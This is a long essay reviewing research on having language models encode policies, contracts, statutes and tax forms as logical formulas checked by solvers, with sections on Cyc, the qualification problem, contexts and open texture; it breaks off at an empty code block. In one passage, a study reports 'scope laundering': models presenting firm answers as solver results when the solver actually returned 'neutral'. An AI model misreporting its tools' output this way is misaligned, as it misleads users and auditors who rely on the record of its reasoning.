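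First, a language model reads the policy and writes a vocabulary, a list of variables with a type and an English description for each. For instance, `isLowSeason` is true or false, and `feeAfterDiscount` is a number. The model then writes the policy's rules as formulas over these variables, and an expert can correct them. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion in the same vocabulary. The last step uses an SMT solver instead of a language model. The solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, and here it looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows from the rules and premises.

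The park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of their admission with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. But anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says she can't.

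The chatbot's claim that she can't visit is true only if she doesn't use credits. Without them, the discount and the processing fee bring the low-season price from $37.50 to $32.50, and tax raises it to $35.75, so she can't get in. If she uses credits, her fee is $38.13, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost her $9. She pays the remaining $23.13 in cash, which brings her spending to $32.13 before tax and $35.34 after it, so she can get in. The solver finds both cases, so the claim has the status "neither". Two Claude models from 2025 wrongly classified the chatbot's answer as valid.

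The solver's arithmetic is reliable, but the verdict depends on how the model translated "the final expense". In Amazon's version, the tax applies to what the visitor actually spends. If the phrase instead means the admission fee of $38.13, the tax is $3.81 and she needs $35.94, so the chatbot's answer was correct after all.

### Letting the model do the solver's job

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compared using a solver with relying on language models to read the formulas themselves, on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each task pairs a clause with a statement that may follow from it, contradict it, or do neither ("neutral"). Five models turned the clauses and statements into formulas. The researchers ran the Z3 solver on these formulas, and separately prompted each model to run the solver and report a classification.

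All five models scored higher when they answered directly than when they used the solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 83.0% directly and 74.5% with the solver. The size of this gap is doubtful because the paper's breakdown of Claude's solver errors adds up to only 12%, which would put the solver ahead. Some of the other models also lost points with the solver because some of their programs never ran.

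The models often presented a firm answer as the solver's result when the solver, when run, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen without the invalid inputs. If a company kept the formulas as a record of why it made each decision, the record would be wrong in these cases because the formulas don't support the models' answers.

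### Formulas that compile

The easiest test of a translation is whether it compiles, and small models still fail it fairly often. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to translate 443 rules from the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology. The model produced well-formed formulas for 79.2% of them. Most of the rules it failed on were long sentences with several conditions or embedded bullet points. In the study of non-disclosure agreements, 28.7% of the solver programs from Llama 3.1 8B were still unusable after three rounds of repair, compared with none of Claude's.

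As with Lean proofs, the fact that a formula compiles is very little evidence that its meaning is right. Before writing a formula, Mistral had to label each rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. It labelled 86.9% of the university's rules correctly. On 200 clauses from leases, its average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) fell from 0.810 to 0.370, and for permissions it was only 0.038. Leases grant rights in phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. This turns the tenant's right into a duty, and a formula for that duty would still compile.

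### Comparison with a reference encoding

If a correct encoding of the text already exists, researchers can compare the model's version with it. Han, Takashima and colleagues did this for 26 US tax forms in *Law and Order* (2026). A model wrote more than 10,000 lines of Lean, with a function for each box that a taxpayer has to compute. The researchers ran the code on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and had the model rewrite any function that gave the wrong value. They then tested the finished code on returns that accountants had written for a separate benchmark.

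GPT-6's first translation got 95% of the returns for 2025 completely right, and repairs raised this to 100%. The abstract compares the 100% with 66% for "the most advanced LLM", which is GPT-6 working out the returns itself with web search. Writing code therefore accounts for 29 points of the improvement, and the repairs account for the other five.

A perfect score covers only the situations in the test returns, which exercised about 73% of the code's branches (its "if" and "otherwise" paths). Han and colleagues also sampled 50 boxes and used an AI coding tool to look for a proof that Claude Opus 5.5's function matched the reference for every possible input. The tool found 43 proofs and seven counterexamples. Opus was wrong in six of the seven. In the other case, the reference gave qualifying widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the tax instructions specify $200,000, so a simple comparison would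 have counted Opus's correct function as the error.

Institutional policies rarely come with an independent reference to check a translation against. Kaewsawee and colleagues report an F1 of 0.866 for their finished rules, but this score covers only 69 of the 443 rules, and their own project produced the reference.

### Translating back and forth

A roundtrip test needs no reference formula. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies this test to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Both models had to use a fixed vocabulary for each code.

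At first, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the code. When a rule failed, a model judged which of the three steps had gone wrong and redid it, for up to three rounds. This raised the pass rates to between 78.9% and 85.7%. When Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT's translations, the pass rates reached 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

These figures are easy to mistake for accuracy. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights if the bus is on the same roadway. A faithful formula has three conditions:

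```
Meets(d, b) ∧ Flashing(b) ∧ SameRoadway(d, b)  →  MustStop(d)
```

Suppose the model drops the last condition in its first translation:

```
First formula:    Meets(d, b) ∧ Flashing(b)  →  MustStop(d)
Back to English:  A driver who meets a school bus with flashing lights must stop.
Second formula:   Meets(d, b) ∧ Flashing(b)  →  MustStop(d)
```

The two formulas are identical, so the rule passes, but a system that used the formula would wrongly fine drivers on the far side of a divided highway. Now suppose the first formula is correct, but the model drops the condition when it translates the formula back into English. The second formula will lack the condition, so the rule will fail, even though a system would use only the first formula.

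Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss a dropped condition, but it can miss any other error in the first formula too, because the solver compares that formula with a retranslation of itself and not with the statute. If the second and third steps were perfect, every first formula would pass, however badly it misrepresented the law. A failure therefore points to an error in one of the later steps. It can still be a useful warning, since a model that mistranslates a rule there has probably mistranslated it in the first step too. But the test would become less informative if the model translated more reliably between formulas and English.

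The repairs have a similar problem. On the traffic rules, Claude located the fault in the second or third step about three-quarters of the time, and fixing those steps doesn't change the first formula. Much of the rise in the pass rate therefore came without any change to the formulas a user would get.

One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. That difference could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The other four formulas each had one detail wrong but otherwise captured the rule. This is one person's reading, but it suggests that Claude did rather better on single provisions than its 44.7% pass rate on traffic law implies. The models received each provision on its own, so the study doesn't show how well they follow definitions and exceptions in other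 sections.

Comparing the English from the second step with the original rule is a more direct way to find the missing roadway condition. Amrollahi and colleagues did this as a side check with a small language model, which flagged about 16% of the passing rules as having drifted from the original. Some of these flags are wrong, because the small model is easily misled by wording.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built their tool, Monty, around comparing the original text with its back-translation. A language model checks whether each clause in either text has a counterpart in the other. Monty averages eight of these judgements and rejects translations with low scores. It also runs the code to see whether each translation holds, and can ask a user to choose between two candidates.

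The tool was tested on 541 statements about what pieces of Java code should do. In the largest group, 75% of Qwen2.5-Coder's first translations were correct, compared with 91.6% of the translations the whole tool returned. The clause check still can't choose between two reasonable readings of a clause. For example, if a program's documentation calls a number "positive", the writer may mean that it is greater than zero or only that it isn't negative.

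Liu and colleagues also gave the models 66 descriptions of deliberately incorrect statements. GPT-OSS's first translations were right for 54.5% of these, compared with 85.3% on the main set. The researchers suggest that models are biased towards statements that look valid. This bias could matter for law, because a statute with a drafting mistake remains in force until a court or legislature deals with it, and an encoder shouldn't quietly correct the mistake.

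### Agreement among several translations

Amazon's service has three language models translate the same answer and uses the solver to compare the translations' meanings. By default, it then checks a claim only if all three translations support it.

Bayless and colleagues report that the method "exceeds 99% soundness". An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions in which the service does not wrongly approve an answer, so a soundness above 99% doesn't mean that more than 99% of approved answers are right. They tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, which builds on a set of questions about British government policies. It wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, for a soundness of 99.4%.

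But a service that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. This one approved only 179 answers, and about one in 18 of those approvals was wrong. It withheld approval from 962 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 85%. This can happen because the translations disagree, because the vocabulary can't express the answer, or because the conclusion doesn't follow from the rules as the model wrote them.

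The table compares the service with Claude Sonnet 4.5 acting as a judge with no solver.

| Method | Soundness | Wrong approvals | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 97.9% | 35 | 400 | 92.0% |
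| Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |

Requiring agreement removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. This might suit a hospital, where a wrong approval could be very harmful. But the service's stated aim is that people can rely on the answers it approves, and on that measure it was only about two percentage points better than asking Sonnet. It also gives users the rules behind each verdict, which they can check.

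As with human encoders, agreement among models doesn't show that a translation is right. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from Amazon, discusses the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One translation accepts any valid credential. A stricter one requires both computers to prove their identity with certificates, and a third also requires a signed token showing that the client may make payments. For a service that handles credit cards, industry rules require proof of authorisation for payments, so the first translation is too lax, but a majority vote would still select it if most of the models chose it.

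A majority vote among translations picked an unsafe formula, one that allowed something the requirement should exclude, in 25% of 20 cases that experts judged. Acar and Goldweber instead order the translations from strict to lax. They start with a strict one and move to a laxer one only if a language model judges that the extra situations this allows still meet the requirement. Their method picked no unsafe formulas in the 20 cases. It picked at least three in 152 further statements, and there may be more because they inspected only the choices that an AI judge had flagged.

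### Human review

A reviewer who knows the law can notice mistakes that automatic tests miss. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) studied AI translations of the EU's data protection law. One AI agent wrote a scenario, a rule and a list of facts. Four others scored them for realism, format, logic and legal accuracy, and the first agent revised its work until the average score reached 70 out of 100. From 400 samples that passed, the researchers picked 120 that looked clear. Six annotators reviewed these, and then a legal expert did.

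Some of these rules were still wrong. In one scenario, a manufacturer hires an occupational health provider to assess its machine operators. The provider may process their medical data under Article 9(2)(h), which covers occupational medicine. The manufacturer then asks for the underlying details, including anxiety scores and medication, to use in workforce planning. The AI-written rule treated the health programme as a single unit, so it extended the provider's permission to the manufacturer and approved the request. The rule was well-formed and ran without errors, but the law requires a separate assessment of each organisation and its purpose.

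Nguyen and colleagues found that the translations were most reliable when a right or duty depends on an explicit list of conditions, such as the right to take one's data to a competing service. They were wrong more often for absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that someone breaks by doing nothing. But the study gives no error rate, and because each annotator reviewed different samples, it doesn't show whether two annotators would have agreed.

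### Which errors better models remove

Much of the evidence on legal text comes from models that are no longer the best available. Han and colleagues tested newer models on tax forms and found a large improvement. GPT-5.5's first translation got 17.5% of the 2025 returns completely right, compared with 95% for GPT-6. On the 51 returns for 2024, GPT-5.5 got 29.4% right and GPT-6 got 100%. The low scores are partly due to single mistakes that affect many returns. On a second attempt at the 2024 forms, with repairs, GPT-5.5 still got only 35.3% of the returns right, mainly because it had mistranslated the line that computes the refund, which made every return with a refund wrong.

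Monty's results support the same conclusion. On 96 statements, the first translation was correct 75% of the time for Qwen2.5-Coder and 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The tool's filtering raised the share of correct results by about 14 percentage points for Qwen, but by only two for Opus.

Better models should therefore make fewer of the mistakes that a competent reader would recognise at once, such as a dropped condition, a misplaced "or" or a right translated as a duty. The health data error is probably one of these, since the law on that point is clear. Missing vocabulary can also be fixed. When Kaewsawee and colleagues made Mistral choose property names from a fixed list, it matched the official name for 11 of 15 data protection rules, up from one.

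But the highest scores came from tests on texts that have a right answer. Han and colleagues chose tax forms because the instructions need much less interpretation than statutes. Most of the Java statements began as formulas that a language model then described in English, so a correct translation existed before the text. When a word such as "positive" remains ambiguous, Monty finds an input on which the two readings give different results and prompts the programmer to choose the correct result. A court can't resolve an ambiguity in a decades-old statute this way, because it can't ask the legislature that passed it.

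Wang and colleagues had two people label whether each statement strictly followed from its contract clause, and the two agreed 81% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or was neutral. The researchers had started from existing labels that reflected ordinary legal interpretation. Under the strict standard, they changed 109 of those labels, 89 of them to "neutral".

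One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". It was judged not to strictly imply that confidential information may include spoken information, because it doesn't state that speaking is a form of disclosure. Most lawyers would probably accept the inference without noticing that it needs this extra step. A formula that includes the step and one that omits it are both defensible translations, so even a more capable model would have to choose between them.

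The models also added unjustified steps. One clause required the parties to return materials on request, and a model added rules about permissions and about duties that survive the end of the agreement, which the clause did not mention. The instructions partly encouraged this by telling the models to write down the assumptions behind the contract. Wang and colleagues propose having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a "neutral" result, so that a lawyer can decide whether to accept them.

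## Background knowledge that no text states, and the Cyc project

The confidentiality clause omitted the fact that speaking is a way of disclosing something, since nobody who signs such an agreement needs to be told. Every text leaves out facts like this. A park that lets visitors pay with credits has no reason to announce that they can't use a negative number of them, but a solver will allow for that case unless a rule excludes it.

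Readers need such facts even to work out what a word refers to. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the word "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, use this pair of sentences to show that a reader must know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads.

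Texts leave out exceptions too, even when every word is clear. A US statute once made it a crime to knowingly and wilfully obstruct the mail or anyone carrying it. Prosecutors charged a Kentucky sheriff under this statute for arresting a mail carrier who was wanted for murder. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court held that the statute didn't cover the arrest, although its wording made no such exception. The justices mentioned an old law of Bologna against drawing blood in the streets, which judges had refused to apply to a surgeon who bled a man after he collapsed in a fit. If an encoder translated these laws word for word, the resulting rules would wrongly apply to the sheriff and the surgeon.

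### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the name "qualification problem" to the difficulty of listing every condition a rule depends on. Take the rule that a rowboat can be used to cross a river. It fails if the boat leaks, so someone adds a condition, and then another (¬ means "not"):

```
Boat(b)                                              →  CanCross(b)
Boat(b) ∧ ¬Leaks(b)                                  →  CanCross(b)
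Boat(b) ∧ ¬Leaks(b) ∧ HasOars(b)                     →  CanCross(b)
Boat(b) ∧ ¬Leaks(b) ∧ HasOars(b) ∧ ¬MonsterNear(b)   →  CanCross(b)
```

The sea monster comes from *Missionaries and Cannibals* (McCarthy, 1980), in which McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an annoying but inventive person, who proposes walking to a bridge because the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the person proposes a helicopter. On hearing the solution, the person objects that the boat might leak, have no oars, or be swallowed by a sea monster.

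McCarthy replaces the growing list with one condition: a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. His method, circumscription, then adds the conjecture that nothing prevents it, unless the known facts require that something does. If someone later reports a leak, the conjecture no longer follows and the program withdraws its conclusion. Ordinary logic can't withdraw a conclusion when a fact is added, as McCarthy notes in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*.

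This keeps the rule short, but somebody still has to write down that leaks prevent crossings, and perhaps that a slow leak doesn't matter on a narrow river. The conclusion is also only a guess. McCarthy points out that puzzle solvers assume by convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle mentions. With six real people at a real river, one would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis.

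Doug Lenat, a computer scientist, spent most of his career writing rules such as "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella". *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998) lists more than two dozen assumptions that this rule leaves unstated. The rule assumes, for example, that the person has a free hand and isn't scuba diving, that the wind is below hurricane strength, that people in that culture use umbrellas against rain as well as sun, and that the rain isn't the ammonia kind that Lenat imagines on Venus. He compares the feeling of having found every assumption to a programmer's belief that the last bug is gone, and concludes that some assumptions will always stay implicit.

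This seems right for rules about everyday life, because a real situation has endless details and almost any of them might matter. People can agree that a list is complete, as they do with the rules of chess. A legislature can try to do the same by declaring that the listed exceptions are the only ones, but a court may still resist an absurd result.

### Writing down common sense

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, then worked well on narrow problems but failed on anything their builders hadn't foreseen. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed these failures on a lack of general knowledge. They planned to spend a decade writing down the kinds of facts found in an encyclopedia, along with what its writers assume readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places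 at once. They expected the work to speed up as the knowledge base grew, because someone adding an entry could copy a similar one and edit it.

To find missing knowledge, Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. From the example of the horse and the barn, they got "horses have heads". They then made each fact as general as they could while keeping it usually true, so this one became "animals have heads".

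Cyc's staff saved a lot of work by generalising. Recording separately that no moose is a mouse, that no mouse is a trout, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take roughly a hundred million rules. Instead, they loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule: if neither of two groups contains the other, assume they have no members in common.

Cyc's knowledge base passed 100,000 rules in 1989 and had 15 million by 2016, according to *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). In 2023, Lenat and Marcus reported "tens of millions" of hand-written assertions. Because some of these figures count rules and others count assertions, they show the base's growth only roughly. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu, who went through the project's archives, estimates that it produced about 30 million assertions, cost about $200 million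 and took about 2,000 person-years.

That is about seven dollars per assertion, and seven or eight assertions per hour of work. This is surprisingly fast if, as Lenat and Marcus report, staff checked each assertion by hand before entering it. Perhaps many were minor variations on others.

### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could use a handful of rules to infer that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children. A first step is a significant accomplishment. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and they smile when something makes them happy. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling, combines this assumption with the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that the person is smiling. These steps also serve as the explanation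 for the answer.

Nearly all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so it produces arguments rather than proofs. Lenat and Marcus say these arguments are often a hundred steps long. If every step were a rule of thumb that held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. In practice, some steps are definitions with no exceptions, and a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails, but long arguments still deserve less trust than short ones.

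Arguments can also conflict. Cyc collects those for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them, such as preferring the more specific. Lenat and Marcus imagine a man called Fred who lives in the Spanish city of Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc will prefer the conclusion that Fred does too. (Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home, so a real Cyc with this rule would give a well-explained wrong answer.)

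The staff wrote all this in CycL, a logical language that can express what one person wants another to believe. General reasoning in such a language is extremely slow, so Cyc has over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one type of problem. One of them handles chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States" by storing all the results in advance. A general theorem prover was meant to run when the others failed, but Lenat noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. In about 2013 his team quietly switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

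Cyc never works out its closure, the full set of conclusions that follow from its knowledge base. That set would be impossibly large, since a single step of reasoning from everything in the base could produce tens of billions of conclusions. If Cyc finds no argument for a claim, the base may not support it, or the reasoners may have run out of time.

### Why one consistent base became thousands

Cyc's builders at first put every fact and rule into a single world. By 1989 they had found this unworkable, because claims that are true in one setting are often false in another, such as the claim that Jedi exist, which is true in *Star Wars* but not in reality. The builders divided the base into hundreds of contexts, or microtheories. *Microtheory*, a glossary entry by Cyc's developer, Cycorp, defines one as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named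 contexts.

R. V. Guha, who did most of the work on this mechanism and wrote his doctoral thesis about it, used the notation ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c". McCarthy's *Notes on Formalizing Context*, from 1993, adopts it and gives this example:

```
ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes is a detective")
ist(US legal history, "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")
```

To reason about the Sherlock Holmes stories, a program "enters" their context. It can then write "Holmes is a detective" as a plain fact and combine it with other facts from the stories. When it leaves, it must reattach the context to its conclusions. People do something similar when they assume something for the sake of argument.

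Many claims are neither true nor false in a given context. The justice's mother was born a Jackson, but the stories don't give the detective's mother a maiden name. The claim that her maiden name was Jackson therefore has the status "neither" in the context of the stories.

"True in" can also combine oddly with "and" and "not". Hayes's *IKL Guide*, a manual for a language used to translate between knowledge bases, discusses contexts that are periods of time. Suppose it rained on Saturday morning and was dry in the afternoon. If "true in Saturday" means true at some time that day, then "it is raining" and "it is not raining" are both true in Saturday, although they were never true together. If it means true all day, neither is true in Saturday. "And" and "not" both work normally only when the context is a single moment. The same choice comes up when a statute depends on whether someone was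 resident "in" a tax year.

Moving a claim from one context to another, which McCarthy and Guha call lifting, often means rewriting it to state assumptions that the old context made and the new one doesn't. Lenat imagines a context about infantry combat that assumes all people are men, where someone has written "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". In a context about the general population, this has to become "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife".

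This requires someone to have written the assumptions down, and Lenat admits that his staff hardly ever did. Lifting also took so much computation that Cyc allowed only trivial cases of it. If one context contained "P" and another "if P then Q", a question asked in a third might never get the answer Q. Staff found it slow and distracting to pick the right context for each new fact. When they picked the wrong one, Cyc gave wrong answers, and when they skipped this step, a few contexts grew enormous. In 1998 Lenat proposed describing each context by its position on twelve scales, including time, place, culture and level of detail.

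Contexts let Cyc hold contradictory claims, including the beliefs of people who disagree, without giving them all the status "both". But a claim then no longer has a single status in the knowledge base. Before anyone can look up the answer to a question, they have to decide which context the question belongs to, and this is often unclear from its wording.

### What Cyc achieved

Cyc had some paying users, including Goldman Sachs, which used it for monitoring. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc detected from an organisational chart. The chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

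In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. An intermediate step implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check against the records. This seems a good use of a large base of explicit rules, because researchers can catch a wrong chain by testing its predictions.

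But Lenat had promised much more. According to Liu, he predicted in 1984 that Cyc would eventually learn by reading and by running its own experiments, and he repeatedly announced that the breakthrough was close, but it never came. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. By 1993, outsiders were already discussing how anyone might validate claims about the system's performance (Elkan and Greiner, 1993, *Book Review*).

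### Smith's and McDermott's objections

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith attacked the project's assumptions in a 1991 essay, *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He was responding to a paper in which Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that intelligence mostly requires a great deal of knowledge. Smith thought they had jumped from this broad idea to a detailed engineering plan without a theory of knowledge or meaning. In his view, what a sentence means depends on how and where someone uses it, and much of human understanding comes from taking part in the world, so a system that only stored sentences would lack that understanding.

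Hayes gives a simple example of meaning that depends on use. If a program stores "it is raining now" and retrieves it a week later, the sentence refers to a different day. Contexts handle this case by recording the date. They are less help with Smith's general point, because Cyc's staff had to understand each sentence before they could put it in the right context, and they left most of that understanding unwritten.

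Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper had argued that AI should advance by building large programs and learning from their failures, rather than by settling the philosophy first. Cyc's builders did this when the single world failed and they replaced it with contexts, which is a fair example of the approach working. But such an experiment is persuasive only if other people can see the results, and for most of Cyc's history outsiders could not see them.

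Drew McDermott's *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) criticized the wider movement to write common sense in logic, which he had once supported. He argued that most thinking isn't deduction. A mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects a loose exhaust hasn't deduced it. He also doubted that people could decide what to write down before they knew what program would use it.

In his later work, Lenat accepts much of this. Cyc weighs arguments instead of proving theorems, and some of its specialised reasoners exist because the staff asked human experts how they avoided the slow reasoning that Cyc was doing. Lenat still insisted on separating what Cyc knows, written once in CycL, from the tricks that make it fast, and it counts in his favour that this separation survived for decades. However, the fate of the general theorem prover suggests that McDermott was right about the practical side, since a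 fact written in CycL was of little use until somebody had built a reasoner that could handle it.

### A universal notation

Part of the argument about Cyc was over notation, and there is now a mathematical result on that subject. In *A Theory of Formalisms for Representing Knowledge*, Zhang, Jiang and Quan (2024) ignore the internal form of a knowledge base and consider only which questions have the answer "yes" given which observed facts. They define a formalism as a system of notation in which each well-formed text represents one such knowledge base, and a single program can eventually find every "yes". They call a formalism universal if a program can translate every other formalism into it.

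They prove that universal formalisms exist and that all of them are equivalent in a strong sense. For any two, a program can pair off their texts one to one so that paired texts yield the same answer to every question. The universal formalism they construct consists of programs, and they leave open whether a language that looks like ordinary logic can be universal in general.

So a universal notation is possible, and any two such notations can express the same things. But translating a knowledge base from one to another also preserves every mistake and omission. If the base lacks the exception for sheriffs with murder warrants, so will every translation of it. Similarly, a program in one general-purpose programming language can be rewritten in any other, but rewriting it doesn't help anyone work out what the program should do.

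Zhang and colleagues also suggest that reasoning should be about equally fast in equally expressive formalisms. The theorem doesn't establish this, because two texts can give the same answers but require very different amounts of work. Cyc's builders often stored the same knowledge in several forms for this reason.

### What language models changed

Large language models learned much of this background knowledge without anyone writing it down as rules. In 2023 their knowledge still had strange gaps. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Current models rarely make mistakes like that, and they contain far more knowledge about restaurants, boats and barns than Cyc's staff ever entered.

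Nobody can read through what a language model assumes. A Lean user can print every axiom behind a theorem, and Cyc can list the rules behind an argument and where each came from. A language model can give reasons for its answer, but they may not be what produced it. There is also no list of the facts it accepts, so one has to ask about each fact, and the answer can depend on the wording. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) therefore still describes a comprehensive knowledge resource as a goal. More than thirty researchers wrote it, including some who had worked on Cyc.

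Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine the two approaches by having a language model propose new assertions and Cyc check them against its existing knowledge. Their trial with GPT-3 went badly. They asked it to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and its formula wrongly represented the date, rather than the person, as doing the touching. Today's models translate much better, so the proposal is more realistic now.

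Wang and colleagues propose that a lawyer approve the extra assumptions behind a single result, which doesn't require a universal knowledge base. A lawyer can check an assumption about spoken disclosure in seconds, but noticing a missing assumption is much harder. A lawyer reviewing the mail statute this way would still have had to think of the murder warrant.

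## Terms whose boundaries are not settled

A lawyer who remembered every exception that Congress left out of the mail statute, including the murder warrant, would still have to work out what the statute's words cover. Some words are ambiguous, some are vague, and some have what philosophers call open texture. An encoder has to handle each problem differently.

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean a young person or someone's offspring of any age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives an argument that confuses the two: no child should work, every person is somebody's child, so nobody should work. An encoder can prevent this mistake by giving each meaning its own symbol.

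A vague word, such as "child" in the sense of a young person, has borderline cases. A one-day-old baby is a child, and nobody seems to stop being a child from one day to the next. Together, these claims imply that a 100-year-old is a child, which is a version of the sorites paradox. A legislature can remove the borderline cases by choosing an age, such as 18.

"Mother" has open texture, though it is hardly vague, according to a dictionary entry quoted in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019). For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the baby. Once doctors could implant one woman's egg in another, nothing in the earlier use of "mother" determined which of them was the mother. The British Nationality Act now specifies the woman who gives birth, which settles cases of egg donation but would not settle who is the mother of a baby grown in an artificial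 womb.

### Waismann's argument

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in a 1945 paper, "Verifiability". He was arguing against the view that a statement means whatever observations would conclusively verify it. Suppose you say there is a cat next door, then go and see it, stroke it and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People have no rule for deciding whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or something else, because they have never needed one.

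Waismann thought that nearly all words for things in the world have open texture, meaning that no definition can settle every possible case. People define a term to distinguish what it names from things they might confuse with it. Gold's spectrum, the pattern of light it gives off, seemed to distinguish it perfectly from other metals and from alloys. But a real object has more properties than any definition mentions, and nobody can list them all in advance. A lump of metal could pass every test for gold and also emit an unknown kind of radiation. Chemists could add radiation to the definition, but the next strange lump might differ in some other respect. Waismann therefore thought that more accurate rules can cure vagueness, where people know roughly which cases are unclear, but not open texture.

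Gold may have been a poor example, because chemists now define it by its atomic number, and the radiating lump either has 79 protons in each nucleus or it doesn't. Many philosophers think that words like "gold" refer to whatever underlying nature the samples share, so that scientists discover whether a new case counts. Shapiro and Roberts don't take a side on this, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to choose between these groupings to apply an import tariff, and it chose the one cooks use.

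An encoder could also declare that anything with the right spectrum is gold, whatever else is true of it. This answers the question about the radiating lump, so Waismann's claim is too strong if it means that no definition could cover every case. But the encoder has then also answered questions that nobody had thought about, and people may not accept those answers when the cases arise.

### Vehicles in the park

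The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have some standard instances, or people couldn't use it to communicate. He called these the core of settled meaning. Around the core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases that resemble the standard instances in some ways but not in others.

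Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Toy cars don't come labeled as vehicles under the rule, so somebody has to decide whether they count. The decision can't be reached by deduction, which only starts once someone has classified the object. Hart still thought it could be rational, because a judge can have good reasons for letting toy cars in, even if those reasons don't amount to a proof.

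Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, argued that a rule can be hard to apply even to a term's core cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells his counterexample, in which a group of patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as any car, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that one can't apply even an easy rule without asking what it is for.

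### Four encodings

The park rule itself takes one line:

```
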